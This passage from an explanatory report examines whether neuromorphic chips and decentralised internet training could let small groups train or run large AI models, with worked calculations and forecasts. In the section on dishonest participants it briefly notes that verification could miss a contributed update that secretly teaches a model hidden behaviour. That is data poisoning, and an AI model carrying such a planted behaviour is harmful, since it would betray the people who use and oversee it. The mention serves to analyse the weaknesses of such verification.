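Existing language models also have too few zero weights to match Intel's test. In the model that Abreu and colleagues used, about 35% of the weights were zero, compared with 90% of the connections in Intel's network. The zeros saved some energy but no memory. To store only the nonzero weights, the chip would have to record each one's position, which would take about 7.5 times as much space as storing the full table.

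Intel also claims that Loihi systems can be up to 50 times faster than ordinary processors and use 100 times less energy. Live Science applies these numbers to Hala Point, but Intel's footnote cites papers about smaller Loihi systems. One of those papers is on audio and video processing, which suits the chips well because the signal arrives in real time and much of it doesn't change from one moment to the next.

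### Why spiking networks are hard to train

Gradient descent depends on working out how a small change in each weight would change the error. For a weight w that affects the error E through a neuron's voltage v and its output s, the calculation is

∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂s × ∂s/∂v × ∂v/∂w

Each term measures how much a small change in one quantity changes the next. In a spiking network, the middle term is zero at almost every voltage, because a small change in voltage usually doesn't affect whether the neuron fires. For example, the neuron is silent at a voltage of 0.50 and still silent at 0.51. At the threshold itself, the output jumps and the term is infinite. Because the terms are multiplied together, a zero middle term makes the whole gradient zero, so the weight never changes.

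Researchers get around this with a surrogate gradient. The neuron fires in the normal way, but when the computer works backwards through the network, it replaces the middle term with a smooth hump around the threshold, such as

1 / (1 + 10 × |v − θ|)²

With a threshold of 1, this is 0.83 at a voltage of 0.99 and 0.03 at 0.50. Neurons that nearly fired now get a strong correction and the others a weak one. But the corrections are approximate, and the errors can build up over many layers. Working backwards also takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to store the state of every neuron at every time step. Pan and colleagues add that the leak and the reset make training less stable, and that a fixed threshold can leave many neurons silent or make them fire too much.

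For this reason Pan and colleagues didn't train their spiking models from scratch. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba's ordinary transformer, and converted it. For each list of values x that passes between layers, they set the threshold to the average size of the values divided by a constant k, and then calculated

number of spikes = x / θ, rounded to a whole number

With k = 1, the values 0.2, −0.1, 1.5 and 0.2 have an average size of 0.5, so they become 0, 0, 3 and 0. Small values disappear and large ones turn into several spikes. Rounding has no useful gradient either, so in training the computer passes the correction back as if the rounding step weren't there.

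On a graphics card these counts stay whole numbers, but a neuromorphic chip would turn them into separate spikes, which takes time. Sending the number 256 as single spikes takes 256 steps. Pan and colleagues reduce this to eight steps by giving each binary digit its own place. In their scheme, 69% of the places stay empty and need no work, but a value may need several places, so the saving is smaller than that percentage suggests.

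The conversion took about 150 billion tokens of further training on chips from MetaX, a Chinese maker of graphics processors. Training 7 billion weights on that many tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a small group could rent that much computing for less than $10,000. Before spike coding, the converted model kept nearly 90% of the original's test performance. It scored 66% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 74% for the original.

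Two impressive figures from this work have less to do with spikes than they seem to. For a text of four million tokens, the converted model began its answer more than 100 times sooner than the original would have. It ran on NVIDIA H100s, and the speedup came from a way of looking back over the text that takes less computation. Pan and colleagues extrapolated the original's time because they couldn't run it on texts that long. The second figure is a 40-fold reduction in energy compared with 16-bit arithmetic. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), the paper on the successor, calls that reduction theoretical.

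Conversion also requires first training an ordinary model on graphics processors. Alibaba trained the original on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 120 times as much computing as the conversion. The Loihi 2 and NorthPole tests also used models trained on graphics processors, and NorthPole's 8-billion-weight model needed up to two more weeks on eight H100s to recover the accuracy it lost when converted to shorter numbers. None of these results makes a human-level system cheaper to train, though neuromorphic chips may one day make one cheaper to run.

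### Power bills and robots

Lower energy use can save a small group no more than it spends on electricity. Suppose a gaming card costs $2,000 and runs at full power for three years. It uses about 12,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost $950 at 8 cents each and $3,000 at 25 cents. If electricity were free, the total cost of the card and its power would fall by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. The older estimate is that computing per dollar on graphics processors improves by 32% a year, and at that rate ordinary progress cuts costs by the same factor in one and a half to three and a half years. A forecaster should take at most that much time off the date for energy savings alone, and less if a neuromorphic chip costs more than a gaming card.

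Robots have much more to gain, since they carry their own power supply. An RTX 4090 at full power would drain a one-kilowatt-hour battery in little over two hours, even if the robot never moved. In *WRC2026*, a report from the World Robot Conference in China, Wei (2026) quotes Alois Knoll of the Technical University of Munich, who asks whether the world could still supply enough electricity if it had one to ten billion humanoid robots that relied on today's kind of computing. A billion robots with 450 watts of computing each would use 450 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity demand of the United States. According to Wei, neuromorphic computing is entering robots through perception and low-level control. Small networks can handle the stream of signals in these tasks, which are much like the ones where Loihi has done best and don't require a human-level system.

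### Price, access and software

Neither Loihi 2 nor NorthPole counts as modest hardware, because outsiders can't simply buy or rent one. Intel shares its Loihi systems with a research community of more than 200 members, and Abreu and colleagues note that only members can access the software used in their work. The Next Platform wrote in 2024 that Intel had not commercialised the earlier Loihi machines and would not commercialise Hala Point. NorthPole is a research prototype, and DeBole and colleagues give no price for it. Small neuromorphic chips such as BrainChip's Akida are on sale but are meant for jobs like recognising sounds or images in a sensor.

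NorthPole cards would probably be expensive at first. Large chips full of fast memory are expensive to make, and a NorthPole chip is 800 square millimetres, close to the largest a factory can make in one piece. Even at $500 each, a quarter of the price assumed for the gaming card, the 84 cards needed for an 8-billion-weight model would cost $42,000, plus the cost of six servers, while a single gaming card can run the same model. NorthPole uses an older manufacturing process, and a newer one would fit more memory on each chip, but a chip would need 125 times as much to match the capacity of an RTX 4090.

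Programmers would also need new software. Craig Vineyard, who leads the Hala Point research at Sandia National Laboratories, says in the lab's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* that his team was still developing algorithms that could use a system of that size when the machine arrived. He hoped neuromorphic machines could save energy by taking over some of a supercomputer's tasks, but he wasn't looking to replace all conventional computing. Sandia's Whetstone tool converts some ordinary image-processing networks into spiking ones. Graphics cards have a large software advantage, because hobbyists can download a new open-weight model and often run it the same day.

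Past results may understate what the chips can do. Vineyard's colleague Brad Aimone says small hardware long forced researchers to think small, and he believes the chips' advantage will show best at the scale of a real brain. He may be right, but a small group couldn't benefit until a machine of that scale became cheap.

### The advocates' case

Neuromorphic chips could matter far more to forecasts if Cannell is right about memory bandwidth. He thinks an agent needs 10¹⁴ bytes a second, the bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s. With bandwidth doubling every four years, a single card wouldn't reach that for 27 years. A cheap chip with its memory beside its arithmetic could remove that wait. Hala Point's total bandwidth is 16 × 10¹⁵ bytes a second, 160 times that requirement. Hala Point would also skip the zeros in Cannell's table of the brain's connections.

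But Cannell also believes that a mind needs about as many connections as the brain, and Hala Point can hold only about a thousandth of them. By his estimates, the chips solve the bandwidth problem but make the storage problem worse. The chips would help most if he were right about bandwidth and Byrnes were right about memory. A system that stored 100 gigabytes but had to fetch 10¹⁴ bytes a second would fit in the memory of five gaming cards but need 100 of them to fetch data fast enough. If Byrnes is right about both, a terabyte a second is plenty, one card or a few can already run a human-level system, and a better chip would hardly change the date.

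Intel also hopes that future neuromorphic language models will learn continuously from new data, which would save gigawatt-hours by making periodic retraining unnecessary. The argument for local memory is stronger for learning than for running a model. A graphics card trains efficiently only when it can use each weight it fetches for many examples. An agent that learned from each experience as it happened would supply only one example at a time, so the card would have to fetch every weight it changed and then write it back. A neuromorphic core could change the weight where it was stored.

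If such a system needed only as much experience as a person gets, a small group could train its own on the same hardware that ran it. The chips could then handle the amount of training in the childhood estimate. So far this is a hope. Intel's announcement reports no measurement of continual learning in a language model, and the weights stayed fixed in both the Loihi 2 and the NorthPole tests. Another obstacle, besides memory bandwidth, is that nobody has published a learning rule that lets a model take in new experience as well as a person does. A company with such a rule could use it on graphics cards today and put up with the slow updates.

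El Financiero's *Intel quiere el ‘santo grial’ de la computación* (2026) reports that Intel has partnered with Echo Neural Technologies, a firm founded by the neurosurgeon Eddie Chang, to train algorithms on recorded brain activity and test them against the brain. They aim to process continuous speech with close to the brain's efficiency, a far narrower goal than human-level AI.

Peddie (2026) reports in *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new chip architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one, with the brain's 20 watts as the benchmark. If he succeeds, the chip will arrive between 2036 and 2041. That would leave small groups five to ten years of the two decades for the chip's price to fall and for somebody to write the software.

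## How a model is trained over the internet on many owners' machines

Neuromorphic chips have not yet made training cheaper, so a small group that wants to train a large model may do better to pool its computers with those of other owners. The main obstacle is that the machines must keep exchanging data over connections hundreds of times slower than those inside a data centre.

The simplest way to share the work is for every machine to hold a full copy of the model and train it on different examples. After each batch, the machines average the corrections they calculated for every weight. They all apply that average, so the copies stay identical.

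Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long this would take for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second (Mbps). Each correction is a 32-bit number, and the calculation allows for sending the corrections and receiving the average. One update then takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits a second ≈ 8 days

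DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. If the exchange for each update takes eight days, the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. Faster graphics cards wouldn't shorten the exchanges, because their duration depends only on the connection. At this speed, machines could synchronise a model of at most about 600 million weights within ten minutes.

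### Fewer exchanges

Most runs over the internet rely on some version of DiLoCo, an algorithm that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. It lets the machines work alone for long stretches:

1. All machines start a round with the same weights, θ.
2. Each machine trains its own copy for H steps on its own data, without contacting the others.
3. Each machine r subtracts its new weights, θᵣ, from the old ones to get its total change, Δᵣ.
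4. The machines share these changes, and an outer optimiser uses the average to move the common weights.

In the simplest version, the outer optimiser calculates

new θ = θ − α × (average of all Δᵣ)

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and three machines end their rounds with 0.94, 0.97 and 1.00. Their changes are 0.06, 0.03 and 0, with an average of 0.03. If α is 1, the new common weight is 0.97, the plain average of the three.

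Douillard and colleagues found that machines could take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. Exchanging once every 500 steps cuts the traffic 500-fold and reduces the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek example to about ten.

The loss grows with the number of machines, because each copy drifts in its own direction before the next average. From a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI works out that going from one node to eight hurts performance as much as dividing the training computing by 1.5. (A node is a participating machine or cluster with its own copy of the model.) If every further eightfold increase costs the same factor, the penalty at 10,000 nodes is

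1.5^(log 10,000 / log 8) = 1.5^4.4 ≈ 6

Ten thousand nodes would then achieve about as much as 1,700 in one place. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and it does go far beyond the eight nodes that were measured. But even at this rate, a network that grew eightfold would do about five times as much useful computing.

### Smaller messages

Machines can also send a rougher version of each change. For INTELLECT-1, a model from 2024, the startup Prime Intellect used 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, went much further. They divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took two bits, plus 12 bits to record its position in the block. One block therefore took

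64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

or about 146 times less.

This scheme leaves out more than 98% of the changes in every round, and permanently losing them would do a lot of damage. Each machine therefore stores the changes it didn't send and adds 95% of their value to the next round's changes, a technique called error feedback. Suppose a weight should change by 0.01 in every round, too little to be among the largest 64. The stored change grows to 0.0195 in the second round and 0.0285 in the third, and eventually it is large enough to send.

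Covenant-72B's participants took 30 steps between exchanges. The exchanges in the DeepSeek example would take a little over a year with the same settings, or less than a month with 500 steps between exchanges and the same compression. But developers have not yet tried many of these methods together or at that scale.

The estimate is also too low for a large network that works the way Covenant-72B's did. Every participant downloaded the compressed changes of all the others, so the traffic grew with each new member. One set of changes for 72 billion weights is about 2 gigabytes, so with 20 participants, each had to download about 38 gigabytes per round. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds on average with downloads limited to 500 Mbps, but 38 gigabytes would take ten minutes at that speed. The limit may have applied separately to each of a participant's eight chips,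 which would give the whole machine about 4,000 Mbps. Each round had 20 minutes of computing, so participants on a single 500 Mbps connection would have spent about a third of their time waiting.

Another improvement, Streaming DiLoCo, lets the machines continue training while they exchange the weights, one part at a time. INTELLECT-1's machines, by contrast, trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then stopped for seven or eight minutes to synchronise. Epoch AI calculates that streaming could have supported a model about twice as large on the same connections.

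### Splitting the model

With DiLoCo, every participant has to hold the whole model. A standard training program stores four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, its latest correction and two running averages that the optimiser uses. At 32 bits each, these four numbers take up 16 bytes, so a 24-gigabyte graphics card can hold at most 1.5 billion weights unless the program moves some of this data to the PC's main memory.

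The alternative is to split the model by layers. The first machine runs a text through the first few layers and passes the results, called activations, to a machine that holds the next few. The last machine calculates the error, and the corrections travel back along the same path. Each machine needs memory only for its own layers. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, notes that one layer of Llama 3 70B takes only about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits. Long works for Pluralis Research, a company that trains models this way, so he has an interest in the method's success.

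SWARM, a 2023 system by Ryabinin and colleagues, adapts this approach to unreliable machines. Several machines hold copies of the same layers, and the software sends each batch to an available one, favouring the faster machines. According to Long, SWARM trained a model with 1.3 billion weights over 200 Mbps connections at about half the normal speed.

Splitting a model across machines becomes easier as the model grows, an effect Ryabinin and colleagues call the square-cube law. If the model represents each token by d numbers, each machine sends d numbers per token to the next. The number of weights in each layer, and so the computing per token, grows roughly with d². Doubling d doubles the traffic but quadruples the computing, so a machine needs only half as much bandwidth for each unit of work. However, a larger model may need more machines in the chain, and each extra link adds delay.

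At the sizes that networks have trained so far, the law is not enough on its own. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights that represents each token by 5,120 numbers. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the activations come to

4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 megabits

Sending them at 200 Mbps takes more than three seconds. The typical contributor's machine needed only 0.28 seconds to do its share of the computing for a batch, so it would have been idle most of the time.

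Pluralis shrinks the activations about 100-fold by changing the model's design. Every layer has to build its output from the same set of about 51 patterns, each a list of 5,120 numbers. The sender transmits only how much of each pattern the output contains, and the receiver uses these amounts to rebuild the full list. No information is lost, because every output is a combination of these patterns. The restriction makes the model less flexible, leaving it with 8.6 billion adjustable weights instead of the roughly 12 billion that the same layout would otherwise have.

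Machines that hold the same layers still have to keep their weights in agreement. In Pluralis-8B, they averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, in the background, covering all of them once every 400 steps. Avraham and colleagues found that bandwidth above the 200 Mbps minimum made no difference to how much work a machine did. Machines with the slowest response times did about 40% less work than those with the fastest. Part of that gap comes from the hardware, since the faster-responding machines more often had data-centre cards.

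### Practising on scattered machines

Reinforcement learning, which companies use to teach a trained language model to reason, needs far less communication between machines. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the better ones more likely. Writing the answers takes fewer FLOP than learning from them, but more time on the graphics cards, because a card generating text spends most of its time waiting for data from its memory.

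A machine that only writes answers downloads the model's weights, works alone and sends back text, with no corrections to exchange. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, which a 60 Mbps connection can send in a few thousandths of a second. Downloading new weights is slower. A model with 32 billion weights is 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which takes about 43 minutes to download at 200 Mbps. Developers avoid this wait by letting machines write answers with weights a few updates old while the new ones arrive.

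Prime Intellect used this method in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, starting from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model. More than 800 nodes took part. The software discarded any group of answers that all had the same score, because the model can't learn from such a group which answers are better. That meant generating even more answers, and the nodes that generated them used four times as much computing as those that updated the weights.

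*Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. The paper leaves open whether training on scattered machines caused this or whether this kind of reinforcement learning has wider problems. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally. This kind of reinforcement learning also needs a capable model to start from, so a peer network that relies on it still depends on whoever did the first stage of training and published the weights.

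### What the completed runs produced

Volunteers have trained models together for several years. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early run in which volunteers used consumer hardware to finish in 22 days a job that would have taken eight V100 data-centre chips more than three months. The table lists the main runs since then that trained a language model from scratch, along with two of Meta's data-centre models from 2023. Most of the FLOP figures use the standard rule of six FLOP per weight per token. The MMLU knowledge test offers four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

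| Model | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 approved nodes, each with eight H100s | 32.7% |
| Pluralis's first public run | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 2 × 10²¹ | 303 volunteers | – |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | approved participants | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | at least 70, up to 20 at a time | 67.1% |
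| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | 330 contributors' machines, about 60 at a time | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²² | data centre | 41.7% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²³ | data centre | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is the best evidence that a scattered network can train a useful model. It beat LLaMA-2-70B on two of seven tests, including MMLU, and came fairly close on most of the others, with a little over half as much computing for training. However, it also learned from newer data, and its developers say the comparison isn't fully controlled, so we can't tell from it how much the compression and the missing machines reduced quality. Covenant-72B looks weaker against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a data-centre model newer than LLaMA-2-70B. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74% on MMLU in tests by Pan and colleagues, though they may have used a different test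 procedure. It took about one and a half times as much computing to train as Covenant-72B, but it has a tenth as many weights and fits on one gaming card.

The earlier models did worse. INTELLECT-1 scored below LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests, though it was trained with about a quarter less computing. Consilience 40B, from the startup Nous Research, did no better than guessing on MMLU. Lidin and colleagues tested a version from the first run of a project they described as ongoing, so this may not be its final score.

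The developers report loss for both Pluralis models, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives a final loss of 2.75 for the first run, which used only about five tokens of training text per weight. Pluralis-8B used 58 tokens per weight and reached 2.41. Its loss stayed slightly above that of a comparison run in a data centre, though the comparison run stopped before the halfway point. Both runs used the same restricted design, so the comparison shows the effect of unreliable machines but not of the design. For each unit of rated computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training a similar model.

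0G Labs may have completed a larger run. In a press release, the company claims it trained a model with 107 billion weights over 1,000 Mbps connections in July 2025, eight months before Covenant-72B was publicized (0G Labs, 2026). It began retraining the model in public in March 2026 and promised to release the weights and test results when it finished. The number of weights alone doesn't show that the run was larger, since total computing also depends on how many tokens the model learned from.

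These networks have not yet given their members much more computing than a small group can rent. At the prices given earlier, $100,000 buys about 10²³ FLOP, more than it took to train INTELLECT-1 or either Pluralis model. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-4 took roughly 40 times as much as Covenant-72B. A peer network would have to become far larger before it let ordinary owners train a model that a small group couldn't train on rented machines.

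### Home computers and rented servers

The most capable models trained over the internet were trained on data-centre hardware, not home computers. Each participant in Covenant-72B's training was expected to have at least eight B200s, NVIDIA chips newer than the H100. Even eight H100s would cost about $208,000 at the 2025 price, twice the limit for modest hardware, though people can rent such machines by the hour.

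Pluralis comes closer to the idea of pooled gaming PCs. Its first run used more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards, and many participants had connections slower than 100 Mbps. Only 78 of the 303 participants contributed more than 10¹⁸ FLOP each, which an RTX 4090 at full speed can do in less than four hours.

For Pluralis-8B, the company excluded most data-centre cards to test the system under difficult conditions. Of the contributors' machines, 55% had gaming cards (the RTX 4090 or RTX 5090), 22% had the L40S, a data-centre card, and the rest had professional workstation cards. A machine needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 Mbps. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, far more than a gaming PC, which suggests that many contributors used servers. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a machine might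 have to send and receive 113 to 186 Mbps at busy moments, two to three times the typical home upload speed.

The contributors couldn't have completed the run without Pluralis. The company kept 44 machines in the network, alongside about 60 from contributors. Only its machines ran the first and last groups of layers, which accounted for 30% of the network's rated computing power, and only its machines calculated the averages. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised, but they want later versions to work without a central operator. Covenant-72B also had a central element, because its participants exchanged their changes through Cloudflare's storage service. An authority that wanted to stop the runs could have approached Pluralis about the first and Cloudflare about the second.

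### Machines that disappear or cheat

Contributors' machines joined Pluralis-8B 669 times in 40 days and left 607 times. When one disappears, the software sends the next batch to another machine with the same layers. A newcomer first downloads a saved copy of its layers, which is out of date by the time it arrives. It then takes in the other machines' averages for 400 steps and works on real batches for 100 more before its own weights count. These 500 steps take nearly seven hours at about 50 seconds each, so people who lend a PC only for the evening would add almost nothing.

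In tests on a model with about one billion weights, learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed each round of averaging, and recovered once the faulty machines were gone. Pluralis therefore makes a machine shut itself down if it fails two rounds out of three.

Dishonest participants are harder to deal with. Snewin gives the example of a machine that sends random numbers because they take less computing to produce than real corrections. Covenant-72B rewards people for their computing, which gives them a reason to try this. Its checking system, Gauntlet, applies some of the submitted changes to the model and measures whether they reduce the error on a small sample of text. It also compares how much a change helps on the participant's assigned data and on other data. If it helps more on the other data, the participant has probably copied someone else's work and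 gets a negative score. Gauntlet also scales down unusually large changes so that no single participant can dominate the average. On average, 24 participants submitted changes in each round and the network used those of 17.

These checks can keep out useless work, but they might not catch a change that reduces the error and also teaches the model some hidden behaviour. Pluralis relies mainly on checking that participants run unmodified software, which Snewin calls a weak form of verification.

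### Who can use the finished model

Covenant-72B's developers published its weights, so anyone with enough memory can run the model. Pluralis instead gives each contributor only one group of layers and wants to make it impossible to extract the complete model, so that the model's value stays with the network that trained it. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever holds all the weights. For Pluralis-8B, however, the company had machines in every group and saved copies of the layers, so it could presumably have assembled the model itself. If a network trained a human-level system this way and the protection worked, its members could use the system only through the network and could not run a copy at home.

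## How much computing peer networks can gather

In its 2025 review of training over the internet, Epoch AI concluded that slow connections were unlikely to limit the size of training runs soon, because developers had barely begun to combine the known ways of sending less data. Epoch AI was much less sure that networks could gather enough machines.

Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs on peer networks used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than Grok 4. The largest active network it found was Templar, on which the company Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B. It estimated a useful speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for Templar and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about 300 times as much, for a leading data centre, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta.

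The difference in speed between Fairwater and Templar is probably more than ten times larger than the figure of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for Templar implies. At that speed, Templar would have finished training Covenant-72B in six days, but the settings that Lidin and colleagues published imply about 80 days. Each participant processed about 12 million tokens per 21-minute round, and the network used the work of 17 participants on average. That comes to about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which would make Fairwater about 4,000 times as fast. In its own forecast, Epoch AI treats a network of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s as 30 times larger than today's, which fits the lower speed.

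### When the two trends would meet

According to Epoch AI, the largest peer runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs have grown fivefold a year. The gap therefore shrinks by a factor of four each year, and the time until it closes is

years = ln(gap) / ln(20 / 5)

A gap of 1,000 would close in five years. Epoch AI's answer is five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000 and a date in the middle of 2031. Small changes to the assumptions move the date by years:

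| Assumption | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| Gap of 1,000, growth of 20 and 5 a year | 5.0 |
| Gap of 2,000, same growth | 5.5 |
| Gap of 2,000, but a network needs six times the computing for the same result | 6.8 |
| Gap of 2,000, peer runs grow 14-fold a year | 7.4 |
| Gap of 2,000, peer runs grow tenfold a year | 11 |
| Gap of 2,000, frontier runs grow only 2.9-fold a year | 3.9 |

The factor of six is Epoch AI's rough estimate of the loss with 10,000 nodes. The 14 is the yearly growth factor when the 600,000-fold growth is spread over five full years. The 2.9 is included because companies have also been training for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, but runs could stop getting longer around 2027. Peer networks would eventually reach the same limit.

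A network can grow 20-fold a year most easily when it starts very small. Templar used at most 20 eight-chip machines at a time. At 20-fold annual growth, it would need 400 machines after one more year and 8,000 after two. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the rental price of such a machine at about $50 an hour in mid-2026, so renting 8,000 would cost about $400,000 an hour.

The world's supply of AI computing grows far more slowly, at 3.3-fold a year according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), so a network that grew 20-fold a year would multiply its share of that supply by six annually. Templar's 160 chips are equivalent to perhaps 400 H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was in operation at the end of 2025, which gives Templar a share of about 0.0025%. At these rates, its share would reach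 a fifth after five more years.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million chips, according to Epoch AI, and some of the rest must be idle at times. If 1% of the total ran for 100 days as productively as Grok 4's chips did, they would perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than it took to train Grok 4. But many of the chips outside those three companies belong to other large companies, such as Google and Meta, which have their own uses for them.

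### Donated computers

The largest volunteer network so far was Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move to help researchers understand diseases. During the COVID pandemic it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Epoch AI calculates what a network of that speed could do in 100 days:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

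This is about as much computing as GPT-4's training took, but only if the network ran at its peak speed for all 100 days. Gensyn's *GPT@home* gives the peak speed of GPT-4's cluster as 6.28 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and says that OpenAI achieved only 32% to 36% of it. At the same efficiency, Folding@home would have needed more than nine months. It would probably have been less efficient, because machines training a model together have to keep exchanging data, while each volunteer's computer in Folding@home could simulate its piece of a protein's motion without waiting for the others. For this reason, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns against applying Folding@home's speed directly to AI.

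On the other hand, gaming cards have improved. About 280,000 graphics cards supplied 94% of Folding@home's speed, or about 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, a tenth of an RTX 4090's speed. If volunteers supplied the same number of RTX 4090s, and the cards did useful work at a third of their 16-bit speed, they would do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a quarter of Grok 4's total. Matching Grok 4 in that time would take about a million cards running day and night.

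Each volunteer would use about 1,080 kilowatt-hours over the 100 days, which costs $86 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and $270 at 25 cents. Gensyn argues that such costs limit every volunteer project, since people donate electricity as well as the use of their machines. Gensyn has an interest in this argument because it builds infrastructure for networks that pay contributors, but volunteers would still have to pay for the electricity.

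Many members would also be offline at any moment. Comben's *Can decentralized phone networks power the AI revolution?* describes Acurast, a network that pays people for the use of their smartphones. More than 335,000 phones have joined, but only about 40,000 are fully active on an average day. If the same share of gaming PCs were active, a network would need more than eight million members to have a million active cards. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, had just over five million members at its peak.

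Volunteers have had more success with training that splits into independent pieces. Between 2017 and 2021, they used their computers to train Leela Zero, a Go program that improved by playing more than ten million games against itself. Each computer could play its games alone, much as a machine can write practice answers alone in the reinforcement learning described earlier.

### Paid computers

Bitcoin shows how many machines a network can attract by paying their owners. The owners, called miners, compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winners receive new coins. Epoch AI estimates that replacing the machines would cost about $30 billion, based on the network's speed and the price of new equipment. The same sum would buy an AI data center of roughly one gigawatt, which could do a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the size of Grok 4's.

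The comparison is about money, because miners' chips are built for that one puzzle and can't train a model. Someone would have to persuade investors to spend $30 billion on different chips. Gensyn compares electricity instead, which makes Bitcoin look much larger. Bitcoin uses about 150 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 17 gigawatts. But AI equipment costs far more per watt than mining equipment. At Comben's figure of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt AI data centre, 17 gigawatts would cost about $650 billion, more than 20 times what Bitcoin's equipment is worth.

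Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, is a closer match because its miners used graphics cards. According to Gensyn, it ran on several million of them at its peak. Three million cards as fast as Folding@home's, working at a third of their speed for 100 days, would do about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than it took to train GPT-4 but much less than it took to train Grok 4. Mining didn't require fast connections between cards or enough memory to hold part of a large model, so fewer of the cards might have been useful for training.

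Paying participants also removes much of the saving from pooling computers. The owner of an idle gaming PC may accept little more than the price of the electricity, but the owner of eight B200s can rent them out elsewhere for $50 an hour. At that price, Covenant-72B's participants did about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. H100s rented at $2 an hour, the price used earlier, would do about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar if they were as productive as Grok 4's. On these figures, training over the internet costs roughly three times as much as training in one place.

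Cruz claims that training over the internet is economically attractive with his company's system, which splits a model among single graphics cards. The system makes joining cheaper, since an A100, an older data-centre chip, rents for as little as $1.25 an hour. But the A100s in his test did only about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. He hopes to save money by renting machines that their owners can reclaim at short notice, at discounts of up to 90%. If that worked at scale, a network could become cheaper than a data centre.

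### What a larger network could train

| Computing available | FLOP in one run | About the same as |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B's participants | 5 × 10²³ | one childhood at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Folding@home's peak for 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 |
| 1% of the world's AI chips of 2025 for 100 days | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 times Grok 4 |
| AI chips for the price of Bitcoin's equipment | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6 times Grok 4 |

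If training needs as little computing as Byrnes thinks, a small group could rent enough and wouldn't need a network. If human-level AI takes 10³¹ FLOP, as Cotra's short-horizon estimate implies, even a network with Bitcoin's budget would fall far short. Pooling helps most between those extremes, from the 10²³ FLOP that $100,000 buys to the 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Bitcoin's budget would buy. A system that ran on one gaming card but learned as inefficiently as today's models would need 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, near or above the top of that range.

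Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that the largest peer networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. If training runs were also longer, the networks could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much computing as in 2025. Epoch AI says this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate, but at 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Growth would then run out by late 2028, at about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the computing used to train frontier models grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would be near 10²⁹ FLOP by then, about 30 times higher. Epoch AI's main conclusion, that peer networks are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, therefore holds even in its most favourable case.

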